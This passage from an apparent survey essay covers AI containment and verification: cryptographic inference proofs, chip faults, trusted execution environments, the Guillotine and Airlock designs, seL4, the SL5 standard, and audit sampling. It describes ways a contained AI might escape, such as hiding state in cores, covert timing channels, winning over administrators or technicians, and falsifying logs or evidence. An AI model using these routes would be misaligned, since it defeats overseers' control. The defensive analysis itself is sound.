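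Operators can also divide the work by giving each layer of the model its own proof, as in *NanoZK* (2026), so that separate machines can produce them in parallel. Checking a 12-layer model takes about 22 milliseconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reduces the work even more. The operator commits to every intermediate value, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only the values along one path through the network, with the weights involved. This proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and it isn't zero-knowledge, because the auditor sees some of the weights.

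Encryption and proofs are both feasible for inference on models of about 7 to 13 billion weights, if users can wait minutes for something that normally takes a fraction of a second. That is fast enough for occasional audits of a small model, but not for a busy chatbot.

Proving training is further from practical. At 16.8 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps of adapter training takes almost two days, and the auditor can then check them all in 132 milliseconds on a laptop. Full training changes every weight at every step. If zkDL needs 30 seconds per step for 10 million weights and proving time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 10 billion weights would need over eight hours per step. A run of 100,000 steps would take about 95 years to prove, or a little over a month if the operator could spread the work evenly over a thousand machines.

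## Laboratory evidence that hardware departs from its specification

Cryptographic methods can work without trusting the host, but they are too slow for most uses of AI. The faster methods all need chips that behave according to their logical description. Some of the clearest evidence that real chips also behave in ways this description leaves out comes from experiments in which a computer searched for circuits by trial and error on physical hardware.

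### Thompson's tone detector

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. Ideally, the output would go to 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the wave against a clock, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task couldn't be done. The chip's cells pass on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while the waves take roughly 100,000 times longer to repeat.

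The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which users can rewire by loading a string of bits. It has 64 × 64 cells. Each can compute any logical function of two inputs and exchange signals with its four neighbours. Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner, where 1,800 bits set every function and connection. He searched for a good string with a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on natural selection:

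1. A desktop computer generated 50 random strings.
2. It loaded each string into the chip and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order.
3. It scored the string by how far the average output voltage differed between the two frequencies.
4. It kept the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones by recombining the better strings and flipping a few bits at random.

Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations of 50 circuits took about two weeks. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. After 220 generations, the best one basically copied its input to its output. At generation 2,550, the best one produced waveforms that Thompson says would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and the output switched cleanly after that.

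Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed. A program picked cells at random, fixed their outputs at a constant 0 or 1, and left them fixed if the circuit still worked. This left 32 cells unfixed, some of which had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of them severely degraded the circuit, even though no other cell used the result of its logical function. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

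The scoring rule did not require the chip's transistors to settle at the voltages for 0 and 1, and the final circuit depended on more than logic.

The circuit depended partly on the conditions in which it evolved. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit in the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He did not try a second chip, although he proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once to make them more robust. The circuit worked across the 10 °C range of temperatures that occurred during the search, but when he warmed the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output flickered to the wrong level for a small fraction of the time. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended entirely on the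 behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

### An oscillator search that produced a radio

A later experiment produced circuits that even used signals from outside the hardware. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a board of programmable switches that could connect ten transistors in any combination. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. The score rewarded the right frequency and also a strong output, even if the signal was only noise. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so a score based on frequency alone would have given the search no partial successes to improve on.

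Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits did not oscillate stably. They amplified radio waves from PCs in the laboratory, which were steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

Other circuits depended on things that a circuit diagram would not show. Some worked only while the oscilloscope used to observe them was plugged in, because current flowed to ground through it. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent.

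The researchers also built a simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, but the simulated circuits failed to oscillate. Bird and Layzell argue that a new kind of sensor can't practically evolve in a simulation, because the programmer has to specify in advance every way the environment can affect the circuit. That restriction is the main attraction of simulation for someone building a container, though it is a drawback for someone who wants new sensors.

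### From circuits to programs

Neither search had a goal involving coupling or radio. Each score depended on a voltage, so any physical effect that changed the voltage could change the score. Blind optimisation with direct access to hardware can therefore exploit effects that its designers never thought of. This is relevant to Lampson's worry about listing every channel, because few people would have thought to list the soldering iron.

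An AI program has much less access to the hardware than these searches did. Thompson's 1,800 bits set how the cells were wired, while a program can only choose instructions for circuits that are already wired. An ordinary processor also has a clock, which gives each signal time to settle at 0 or 1 before the next circuit reads it, so small electrical disturbances normally don't reach the program.

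Thompson reports that his earlier attempts failed when the score recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1. The search needed to detect tiny improvements in voltage, which a program that reads only bits cannot do. This is one negative result on one task, so it doesn't prove that a search confined to bits would always fail.

Training a neural network gives an optimiser intermediate access to the hardware. The optimiser changes the network's weights and not the chip's wiring, but it scores the network using the real chip's arithmetic. A network trained on the AMD chip could come to rely on a result of −0.25 where other chips give 0.0. It could not use a radio wave unless the wave changed a number that the program can read. The relevant measure for a program is therefore how often a chip produces a wrong number.

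### How often chips miscalculate

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without any error signal. Google researchers have published some of the best figures on it. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that 5,000 in every million chips that pass factory testing are defective, at least ten times the industry's target, and that about 1,000 in every million silently corrupt data. The rate of silent corruption ranges from 318 to 1,857 per million across computing platforms and is not clearly lower in newer generations.

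Known defective AI accelerators in this study produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours of checking, or one every 1,092 hours. If one chip in 1,000 produces errors at this rate, the average over all chips is about 916 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours, more than 45 times the highest rate of memory faults that Dalrymple considered. At that average rate, a training run on 100,000 chips for 100 days would produce about 220 wrong outputs. The true number could be quite different, because this estimate uses a median in place of an average and doesn't account for operators removing bad chips as they find them.

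ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has measured corruption during its own training runs. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that found 18 incidents, involving 13 faulty GPUs, in 35 million GPU-hours. That is about one incident every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. At the same rate, the 100-day run would have about 120. Incidents and wrong outputs are different measures, and the system checked only some calculations, so the rough agreement with the Google figure is partly luck. Thirteen incidents came in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, after staff had begun removing faulty GPUs.

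Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, so crash records miss most such incidents. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) attributes 50 interruptions, 7.4 per cent of the total, in a job on about 32,000 GPUs to faulty GPU computation. Faulty computation had been the leading cause of interruptions until the operators fixed particular faults and isolated malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. They also wrote a tool to find machines that occasionally produce wrong results without crashing. It runs the same deterministic training job on different servers and compares the results.

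A chip can also pass every test on arrival and begin to miscalculate months later. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment caught a quarter of the cases. Another quarter appeared within two months, 10 per cent within six months, and 40 per cent after about a year. They blame gradual wear from heavy use, while Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects, including some that cause errors only after a period of use. A sample of 23 is too small to settle the cause, but both explanations allow for late failures.

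Memory is better protected than arithmetic circuits, but it also fails. *Story of Two GPUs* lists ten double-bit errors on a cluster of NVIDIA's H100 chips, along with 70 events of a type that NVIDIA's manual does not describe in detail. The hardware reported these, but in one of ByteDance's cases, a single bit of a stored number changed between writing and reading without triggering error correction. Certain access patterns can also alter the data stored in a memory chip.

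### Errors that look like ordinary numbers

A faulty chip is harder to catch when its errors are intermittent. Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. The chip usually gave the right answer, −8.58 × 10²⁰, but occasionally returned something near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. The errors appeared only when the inputs fell within certain ranges.

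Of the faulty chips that Zheng and colleagues tested, the least reliable failed every time it repeated the workload that had exposed its fault, and the most reliable failed about once in 100 million repeats. Their error counters, clock speeds and temperature limits looked the same as those of healthy chips. Two GPUs failed less often when software was added to record every intermediate step. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues examined eight faulty machines that had already passed a round of screening, and the manufacturer's own tests identified only two of them.

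Simulated faults show why simple software checks also miss errors. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU at the level of its logic gates and held one signal at a time at 0 or 1. Their tests produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption and 28,000 crashes, hangs or detected errors. Of 600 million corrupted values, 51 per cent had become zero. Only 1 per cent were infinities or "not a number" codes, which programs commonly check for, and the rest were ordinary-looking wrong numbers. Real defects are more varied than a stuck signal, so the proportions may differ in practice.

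Training loss (the measure of how badly a model predicts its data) is also an unreliable way to detect hardware errors. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted calculations while training two small language models. Most errors in the forward calculation caused a jump in the loss that later faded. Errors in the numbers that decide which earlier tokens the model attends to hardly moved the loss at first, but caused the largest lasting damage. The researchers corrupted 100,000 values at a time in 1 per cent of training steps, far more than a real cluster would normally suffer.

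The most dependable check in these studies is to repeat a calculation and compare every bit, which requires deterministic software. ByteDance found that making training deterministic changed the time per step by less than 0.01 per cent. This supports Dalrymple's view that determinism need not slow training much, and is far better evidence for it than smart contracts are. But deterministic software is not enough for his argument about inward channels, because a defective GPU can give different results on different days when running the same program.

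Persistent defects weaken another part of that argument. Cosmic rays strike at random, but every incident in the study by Lei and colleagues was repeatable on the same GPU. A program that noticed such a recurring fault might in principle recognise that it was back on the same chip.

### Simulated physics and host physics

When a host simulates a guest machine, the simulated physics is the rule that the host applies to the guest's world, such as the 512-entry table for the Game of Life. The host physics is what happens in the real chip, where transistors switch, draw current, warm up and sometimes fail.

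A guest's own circuits exist only in the simulated physics. If an operator loaded Thompson's circuit into a simulator that modeled only logic, the unconnected cells would do nothing, and the circuit would probably fail. Bird and Layzell's failed simulation suggests that simulating transistors is a poor way to test whether an AI would exploit electrical effects on real hardware, because the test can reveal only effects its programmer already knew about.

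The host physics does not go away:

| Property of the host | What a guest without a clock can observe | What someone outside can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Nothing | How long each simulated step takes |
| Power and heat | Nothing | Both, and they can vary slightly with the guest's data |
| Faults | Any wrong value that reaches its simulated memory | Only the faults that some check catches |

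One of ByteDance's defective GPUs took 50 times longer than normal to do high-precision multiplications and got every one wrong. A guest on that chip would not detect the delay, but it would encounter the wrong results.

A computer with no network connection can still physically leak signals. Simulation, unlike encryption, does not stop these signals from revealing the guest's data, because the real circuits process the data in readable form.

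Faults matter more the longer a simulation runs. On a defective accelerator with Google's median error rate, about one in 390,000 answers from the 10-second gate simulation described earlier would contain a wrong value, while each 116-day answer from the cellular automaton would contain two or three. In the Game of Life, one wrong cell can destroy a glider and so change the result.

An operator can catch most such errors by running the simulation on two chips and comparing the grids, because two chips are unlikely to have the same defect. This doubles the computation and doesn't address timing, power or heat, which require changes to the host's hardware and its surroundings.

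## Designs and prototypes for isolating AI at the hardware level

Processors on sale today already include some protection of this kind. Chip makers added it for cloud customers who wanted to run programs on rented machines without having to trust the owner. It takes the form of a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor designed to keep its memory and state out of reach of the rest of the machine. A TEE that holds a complete virtual machine is called a confidential virtual machine. AMD sells a version called SEV-SNP, Intel sells one called TDX, and Arm has designed one called the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA).

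In Arm's version, as *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the host's hypervisor still hands out memory and decides when the guest runs, so it can slow the guest down or stop it. But a small piece of trusted firmware (software built into the machine) controls which memory belongs to the guest, and the hardware prevents the host from reading that memory.

### Attestation step by step

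A customer also needs evidence that a distant machine really has a TEE and has loaded the right software in it. Attestation provides this in four steps:

1. **Measured start-up.** Before the guest runs, the firmware calculates a hash of its starting contents, such as the kernel (the core of its operating system) and the start-up settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the contents changes. When more software loads later, the firmware can hash the old fingerprint together with the new item.
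2. **Fresh challenge.** The verifier picks a new random number and sends it to the guest, which passes it to the firmware.
3. **Signed report.** The firmware puts the fingerprints and the challenge into a report. The hardware signs the report with a key that outsiders can trace back to the chip's maker.
4. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the fingerprints with a list of expected values. If everything matches, it may send the guest passwords or other secrets.

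In a toy version, the fingerprint starts at 0. For each item, the firmware multiplies the fingerprint by 31, adds the item's number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. A kernel numbered 12 gives 12. Settings numbered 45 then give 12 × 31 + 45 = 417, which leaves a remainder of 29. If someone swaps in a kernel numbered 13, the result is 13 × 31 + 45 = 448, which leaves 60, and the verifier rejects it. The challenge stops the operator from reusing yesterday's report, which contains yesterday's challenge number. Real hashes are long enough that nobody can feasibly find a different kernel with the same fingerprint.

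The attestation report describes the software at the moment the firmware measured it. A kernel with a security flaw has the same fingerprint before and after someone exploits the flaw. Abdollahi and colleagues write that attestation does not prove that an agent is honest or that the measured software "remains uncompromised". Neither a valid report nor a cryptographic proof of a model run shows how the model will behave or what else the company is running.

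Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated commercial trusted execution environments. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that AI chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. This gap matters more for verification than for containment.

A more basic drawback for containment is that a TEE protects the guest from the host, whereas containment requires protecting the host from the guest. An AI placed alone in a TEE would be hidden from the people monitoring it, and the TEE would not limit what the AI sent out.

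### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a new kind of processor to contain a trained model that may be malicious and may study its container to find a way out. On an ordinary chip, the hypervisor and its guests take turns on the same processor cores (the units that execute instructions). Caches, which keep recently used data close to the core, can then hold traces of both, and a guest may learn about the hypervisor from those traces.

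Guillotine has two types of core, each with its own memory and caches. Model cores run only the model's code, and hypervisor cores run only the hypervisor. No wires lead from the model cores to the hypervisor's memory, so the model has no instruction that could reach it. Guillotine therefore doesn't need the elaborate rules that ordinary hypervisors use to control which parts of a shared memory each guest may use.

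Wires run from the hypervisor cores to the model cores, so a hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its registers and memory, run it one instruction at a time, or switch it off. It can also set watchpoints, which raise an alert when the model reaches a certain instruction or memory location. Another command clears all leftover state inside a model core. Mickens and colleagues included it because a model might otherwise hide information in the core to use later.

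The hypervisor also locks the executable memory, which holds the model's instructions, so that the model cannot change them or add new ones. This is meant to stop the model from rewriting itself into something more capable. The lock is limited because programs can also change their behaviour through data. If the locked code includes an interpreter for a programming language, the model can write a new program as text and have the interpreter run it. Mickens and colleagues would also protect the memory that holds the weights, but a language model's behaviour depends on the text it has read and written so far as well, and that text has to change for the model to work.

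The model communicates with the outside only through ports. To fetch a web page, for example, the model writes a request in a small area of shared memory and sends a signal to a hypervisor core. The hypervisor examines the request and, if it is acceptable, contacts the network card itself, puts the result in the shared area and signals back. The hardware limits how often the model can send signals, so it can't overwhelm the hypervisor. Because the model never controls a device directly, the hypervisor can log everything that goes in or out.

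In Guillotine, a "misbehavior detector" determines which requests are acceptable. Mickens and colleagues treat it as a black box and include it in the trusted computing base. It might screen the model's inputs and outputs, or interrupt a calculation when it recognises a dangerous pattern inside the network. Guillotine depends mainly on this detector to catch harmful answers sent through permitted ports.

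The detector's verdict can move the model between six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports, subject to the usual checks |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed logs |
| Severed | All ports close, but the model cores stay on so that the hypervisor can examine them |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the cables in a way that staff can reverse |
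| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so staff must replace them before the model can run again |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the cores, the cables and the cooling equipment |

The hypervisor can move the model to a stricter isolation level by itself, but it can never relax the isolation. Relaxing it requires the agreement of at least five of the seven administrators at a control console, while tightening it requires only three. An AI that had won over four administrators could not get its isolation relaxed, and the other three could still tighten it. An AI that had won over five could get its isolation relaxed and block any vote to tighten it. The low threshold for tightening also means that three administrators could have the data centre flooded.

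The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange regular signals called heartbeats. The system goes offline if either side stops receiving them or if the hypervisor fails one of its internal checks. An ordinary cable fault would therefore shut the model down, which is reasonable for an experiment but expensive for a commercial service.

Mickens and colleagues extend the design beyond the machine itself. Before loading a model, the console uses attestation to check that the Guillotine hardware and software are genuine. The hypervisor identifies itself to every computer it contacts, as a warning that the connection may involve a dangerous AI, and it refuses connections from other Guillotine systems to stop models from improving one another. Inspectors visit periodically to look for tampering and for any extra hardware that the AI might have persuaded a technician to install. The law would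 require dangerous models to run on such systems, and would reduce the liability of companies that complied.

Nobody has built the Guillotine processor, and Mickens and colleagues report no measurements of its speed, cost or resistance to attack. Separating the cores should prevent leaks through a shared cache, because the cores no longer share one. This argument is sound but covers only the main processor.

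### The problem of the GPUs

Although GPUs do most of the computation, Guillotine treats a GPU as one more device behind a port, like a network card. The model cores prepare requests, and the hypervisor passes them to the GPU. Most of the weights and intermediate results would then be in the GPU's memory, outside the area that the special wires and locks protect. The paper describes no GPU equivalent of pausing a core, clearing its state or locking its instructions.

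The arrangement also undermines the plan to keep the hypervisor small and simple. If the hypervisor operates the GPU directly, it needs a GPU driver, which has a million or more lines of code. The alternative is to run the driver on the model cores and have the hypervisor check the low-level commands the driver produces, but then the hypervisor must interpret those commands well enough to detect dangerous ones.

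The ports could also slow the model down. If one token takes 300 separate GPU operations and each request through a port takes 10 microseconds, the ports would add 3 milliseconds per token. Llama 3 8B needs at least 5 milliseconds per token on an H100, so each token could take up to 60 per cent longer. Sending all 300 operations as a single request would make the delay negligible, but the hypervisor would have fewer chances to inspect the calculation as it ran.

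### Airlock

Airlock uses the kind of TEEs that chip makers have already designed. Researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft built it after AI agents had repeatedly escaped from their sandboxes. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running programs, editing files and visiting websites. Developers usually check these actions with a program called a supervisor, but an agent that takes over the supervisor can rewrite the rules and the logs.

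Abdollahi and colleagues put the agent in one confidential virtual machine and the supervisor in another. They assume the agent has already taken complete control of its machine, including the kernel, and that the host may be helping it. The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk. The supervisor's machine provides all of the agent's files and network connections through a block of memory that the two machines share and the host cannot read.

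When the agent tries to open a web page, the following happens:

1. A small program in the agent's machine intercepts the attempt and passes it to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor checks the address and the type of request against a list that the user wrote beforehand.
3. If the list permits the request, the supervisor opens the connection from its own network card and relays the data.
4. If the website needs a password, the supervisor inserts it. The agent has only a fake one, which is useless anywhere else.

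An agent that disabled the program in the first step would gain nothing, because it would have no other way to reach the network. Similarly, the supervisor's machine holds the disk and checks each file request against a list of places where the agent may read or write.

The firmware sets up this arrangement before the agent starts. Each machine supplies a policy that identifies the other by its fingerprint. If the policies match, the firmware gives both machines access to the shared memory, removes any memory the agent's machine shares with the host, and blocks all later changes. The attestation report covers these settings too, so an outsider can check which software supervises the agent and confirm that the agent is cut off from the host's memory.

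The logs are tamper-evident. Each record contains a hash of the one before it, so changing an old record would alter every later hash. Every two seconds, the supervisor's machine sends a batch of records to a ledger run by Microsoft, which accepts new entries but never changes or deletes old ones. A new encrypted web connection must wait until the ledger confirms its record, because nobody can take back data once it has left. If the agent later took over the supervisor's machine as well, it could hide only the last few seconds of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and address look-ups. When nothing is happening, the machine sends a heartbeat record every ten seconds so that an auditor can distinguish an idle agent from a broken log.

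No processor with Arm's CCA was on sale when the researchers built the prototype. They used an emulator to check that it worked and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost development board. The board lacks the CCA hardware, so software imitates the isolation. The timings are therefore approximate, and they don't measure how well the real hardware would contain an agent.

The first test measured how quickly the two machines could signal each other. The median round trip took 38.5 microseconds when the host carried the signals and 9.9 microseconds when the firmware delivered them directly. Keeping the host out of the exchange also improved secrecy.

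When moving large amounts of data, throughput was 51 to 70 per cent lower than between two programs exchanging data inside a single machine, falling to between 4.1 and 13.5 gigabits per second. Most file operations lost no more than 14 per cent of their throughput. The exception was a test that forced every small write onto the disk before continuing, where throughput fell by 35 per cent and each write took 2.5 times as long.

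These losses mattered less in realistic use. The researchers gave an agent 12 tasks, such as editing images and searching the web, and ran each one six times. The average time per task rose only 7 per cent, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model to reply. Sending the logs to the ledger raised the average to 95.0 seconds, and nearly all of that increase came from a delay of about a quarter of a second on each new web connection. The total delay of 11 per cent seems acceptable for a supervisor that the agent can't easily reach.

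The researchers did not test whether the prototype resists attack. They argue from its design that it is secure, and that argument depends on a large trusted computing base. This base includes Arm's hardware and firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine, which runs a full Linux kernel with millions of lines of code. The supervisor's machine must also process requests from a hostile agent without error.

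Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, flaws in the hardware or firmware, and attempts to make the system unavailable. They accept that an agent working with the host could still use covert channels based on timing, shared hardware and the few device settings the host continues to handle. They also exclude misuse of permitted services, so if the user allows the agent to post on a website, Airlock will relay whatever it posts.

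The model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, ran on OpenAI's servers during these tests, and the board handled only the agent's software and files. Airlock therefore controls what an agent does on a particular machine but doesn't contain the model's weights or the GPUs that run them.

### What a verified kernel adds

One response to the amount of code in Airlock's trusted computing base is to prove that the most important part is correct. This has been done for seL4, a very small kernel that can also act as a hypervisor. Mickens and colleagues want the same kind of proof for Guillotine's hypervisor. They cite seL4 as evidence that such software can be free of memory leaks, functions that never finish, and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its block of memory.

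The main proof shows that the kernel's C code can never do anything its specification does not allow. The specification is a mathematical description of what each kernel operation should do. Because it allows no buffer overflows, the code has none. Further proofs show that if the kernel's settings give two guests separate memory and no permitted connection, neither can read or change the other's data. This is a form of Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference, proved for a real kernel instead of a simplified machine.

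The proofs assume that the processor executes every instruction correctly, but about one chip in 1,000 does not, according to Google's figures. They also assume that the start-up code has prepared the machine properly and that no device can write to memory without permission. They do not cover the programs that run on top of the kernel, so if a laboratory rebuilt Airlock on seL4, the supervisor and its rules could still contain mistakes.

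The proofs also don't cover timing. Suppose guests A and B take turns on one core. The kernel prevents B from reading A's data, but B's own memory accesses may be faster or slower depending on how A used the cache. The proof still holds because B always reads the correct values, but B can infer something about A from the timing. If A and B swap 1,000 times a second and each swap reveals one bit, A could send B a 256-bit cryptographic key in about a quarter of a second.

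Research on timing isolation, much of it using the seL4 kernel, tries to stop guests from leaking information to each other through timing. The kernel gives each guest its own section of any cache that several cores share. Whenever it switches guests, it clears the smaller caches and other leftover state inside the core. Clearing takes longer when there is more to clear, so the delay could itself reveal information about the previous guest. To prevent this, the kernel waits until a fixed amount of time has passed before starting the next guest.

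The kernel can do this only if the chip has instructions for clearing all of that state, and many chips lack them. Guillotine's command for clearing a model core would meet this need, and its separate cores avoid most of the problem. Traffic on shared memory connections is harder to hide. Taking away the guest's clock, as Dalrymple suggested, hides delays only from the guest.

### What the SL5 standard asks for

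*SL5 Standard for AI Security* covers the whole building. Its name comes from Security Level 5, the highest level in a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. A system at this level should plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues picture an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The standard is a first draft from March 2026 and mainly covers measures that take years to prepare.

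Under the draft, a laboratory would keep its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Computers on this network that handle the weights of the most capable models sit in Weight Enclaves, which have stricter rules and each occupy a single site. Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run there, and researchers may not run code interactively. Experiments that an AI designs run elsewhere on the closed network, in confined machines with few privileges. The rooms have electromagnetic shielding and filtered power supplies to guard against the kind of leak that the Bell researcher found in the cipher machine.

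The most distinctive requirement is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. It relies on weights being much larger than useful answers. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If the hardware lets out no more than a million bits per second, copying the weights would take about 185 days, even if nobody noticed. The same connection could carry more than 60,000 tokens of text per second. The draft doesn't specify a maximum rate, so these figures are only an illustration.

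This limit works however the data leaves the enclave's computers, provided that it crosses the limited connection, so it is a good defence against undiscovered flaws. But it protects only secrets that take up a lot of data. A password, a short description of a new training method or a harmful instruction to a person outside would get through almost immediately.

The standard also covers GPUs, which Guillotine and Airlock largely leave out. Thiergart and colleagues want every AI chip in an enclave to hold its own secret key, provide its own attestation, run only signed code, encrypt its traffic with other chips and block the host from reading its memory. They report that current products fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, the GPU does not control its own memory protection, which depends on a TEE in the main processor. They also worry that a hostile host could combine approved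 operations into a sequence that leaks data. They urge laboratories to approach chip makers early, because such protections take years to develop.

SL5 chips would be designed to keep out thieves, so they would hide the model from everything outside, including a hypervisor on the host. This conflicts somewhat with Guillotine, whose hypervisor inspects the model from outside. Overseers could still run signed monitoring software inside the enclave, but it would share the chip with the model it monitored. Thiergart and colleagues list AI systems that try to copy themselves out as a threat and expect defences against states to help with much of it, but their draft has no measures specifically for that threat yet.

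### Grading the evidence for containment

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a way to judge how much confidence a laboratory could place in any of these designs. It treats a sandbox as an experiment and grades the evidence from it as absent, weak, moderate or strong on 15 dimensions, including containment, the ability to record what happens, realistic timing, and testing with deliberate attacks. Each grade is relative to a particular claim, so the same sandbox may provide strong evidence for one claim and none for another.

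For containment, an assessor would ask for network diagrams, firewall rules, access records and tests of the emergency stops. A strong grade requires a tested boundary and a tested means of intervening. The grade is moderate if the protection is documented and plausible but not fully tested.

The grades combine by a weakest-link rule. If D is a claim, Rel(D) is the set of dimensions it cannot do without, and e(d) is the grade on dimension d, then the support for D can be no higher than

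L(D) = the lowest e(d) for any d in Rel(D)

In one example, an agent completes many tasks on imitation websites, and someone concludes that it would be safe with real accounts. The records are complete and anyone can repeat the test, so two dimensions are strong. But nobody has shown that the controls would limit the agent's use of a real account. Because that dimension is absent, the claim is unsupported, and running ten thousand more tasks on the imitation websites wouldn't help.

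Under the same rule, the claim that Airlock would contain a hostile agent on Arm's real hardware has no support. The boundary is well documented, which might earn a moderate grade for containment. But attack testing is absent, because the researchers report no deliberate attacks on the prototype and tested it only on machines that imitate the hardware. The narrower claim that Airlock adds about 7 per cent to the time for these 12 tasks on this board has much better support.

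Singh and colleagues stress that the rule sets only an upper limit. Even strong grades on every dimension would not prove that a system is safe, and the grades do not translate into a probability of failure. The result also depends on which dimensions the assessor considers necessary. The method is still useful for identifying the next test worth doing, which for Airlock is an attack by skilled people on real CCA hardware.

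They also consider an AI or an outsider who tampers with the experiment to make the evidence look better than it is. Under the weakest-link rule, raising a grade helps only if it was the lowest, so the attacker has to falsify every weak point. Airlock's external ledger makes records of files and connections harder to falsify, but it doesn't keep a complete record of what the agent computed.

The table compares the designs by what they rely on and how far anyone has tested them.

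| Design | What has to work correctly | What exists | What researchers have measured or proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE with attestation | The processor, its firmware and signing key, and the verifier's list of expected values | Commercial products from AMD and Intel, and a published design from Arm | Physical access has defeated commercial versions |
| Guillotine | New processors, the hypervisor, the misbehaviour detector, the physical switches and at least three of the seven administrators | A design on paper | Nothing |
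| Airlock | Arm's hardware and firmware, the supervisor's whole machine including Linux, and the external ledger for past records | A working prototype on an emulator and a board that imitates the hardware | Speed, but not resistance to attack |
| seL4 | The processor, the start-up code and the limits on devices | A working kernel | Proofs that the code follows its specification and keeps guests' memory separate, without covering timing |
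| SL5 standard | Buildings, staff, suppliers, and AI chips with features that current products lack | A first draft | Nothing |

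## Tests of methods for checking which computation was run

Attestation shows outsiders which software a machine loaded, but not which prompts it answered or whether it was also used to train a new model. The most direct way to check what a company says it computed is to repeat some of the work and compare the results.

### Repeating a random sample

For a service that answers prompts, the check could go like this:

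1. For each answer, the operator records the prompt, the output, the version of the weights and the random seed, a number that fixes every random choice the software made.
2. The operator sends the auditor a hash of each record, which commits the operator to its contents.
3. Later, the auditor picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator delivers the matching records, with the weights, to hardware that the auditor trusts. This hardware repeats the calculations and reports only whether the outputs match.

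The auditor doesn't have to repeat much. If a fraction p of the records is false, a randomly chosen record is true with probability 1 − p, and n randomly chosen records are all true with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1 per cent of records are false, an auditor who checks 3,000 at random has a 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance of finding at least one false record. The total number of records hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than 3,000. For the same confidence, the auditor needs about 300 checks if 1 per cent of records are false and about 30,000 if 0.01 per cent are. Even with 30,000 checks, the auditor would almost certainly miss a single false record among a billion.

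This works against an operator who cheats on a large scale. A company that secretly uses 1 per cent of its declared chips has to explain what those chips were doing. If it invents records of ordinary work, about 1 per cent of its records are false, and 300 checks will probably expose it. It could also claim that the chips were idle, so the auditor also needs a power reading or similar evidence.

But if the secret work runs on chips that the auditor doesn't know about, it produces no records. Every record the company hands over can then be true, so p is 0 and the formula gives 0 however many checks the auditor does.

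The cost of checking is modest. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, considers an auditor who repeats 3,200 requests a day, each with 6,000 tokens of prompt and answer, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. At two operations per weight, this takes

2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 = 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations,

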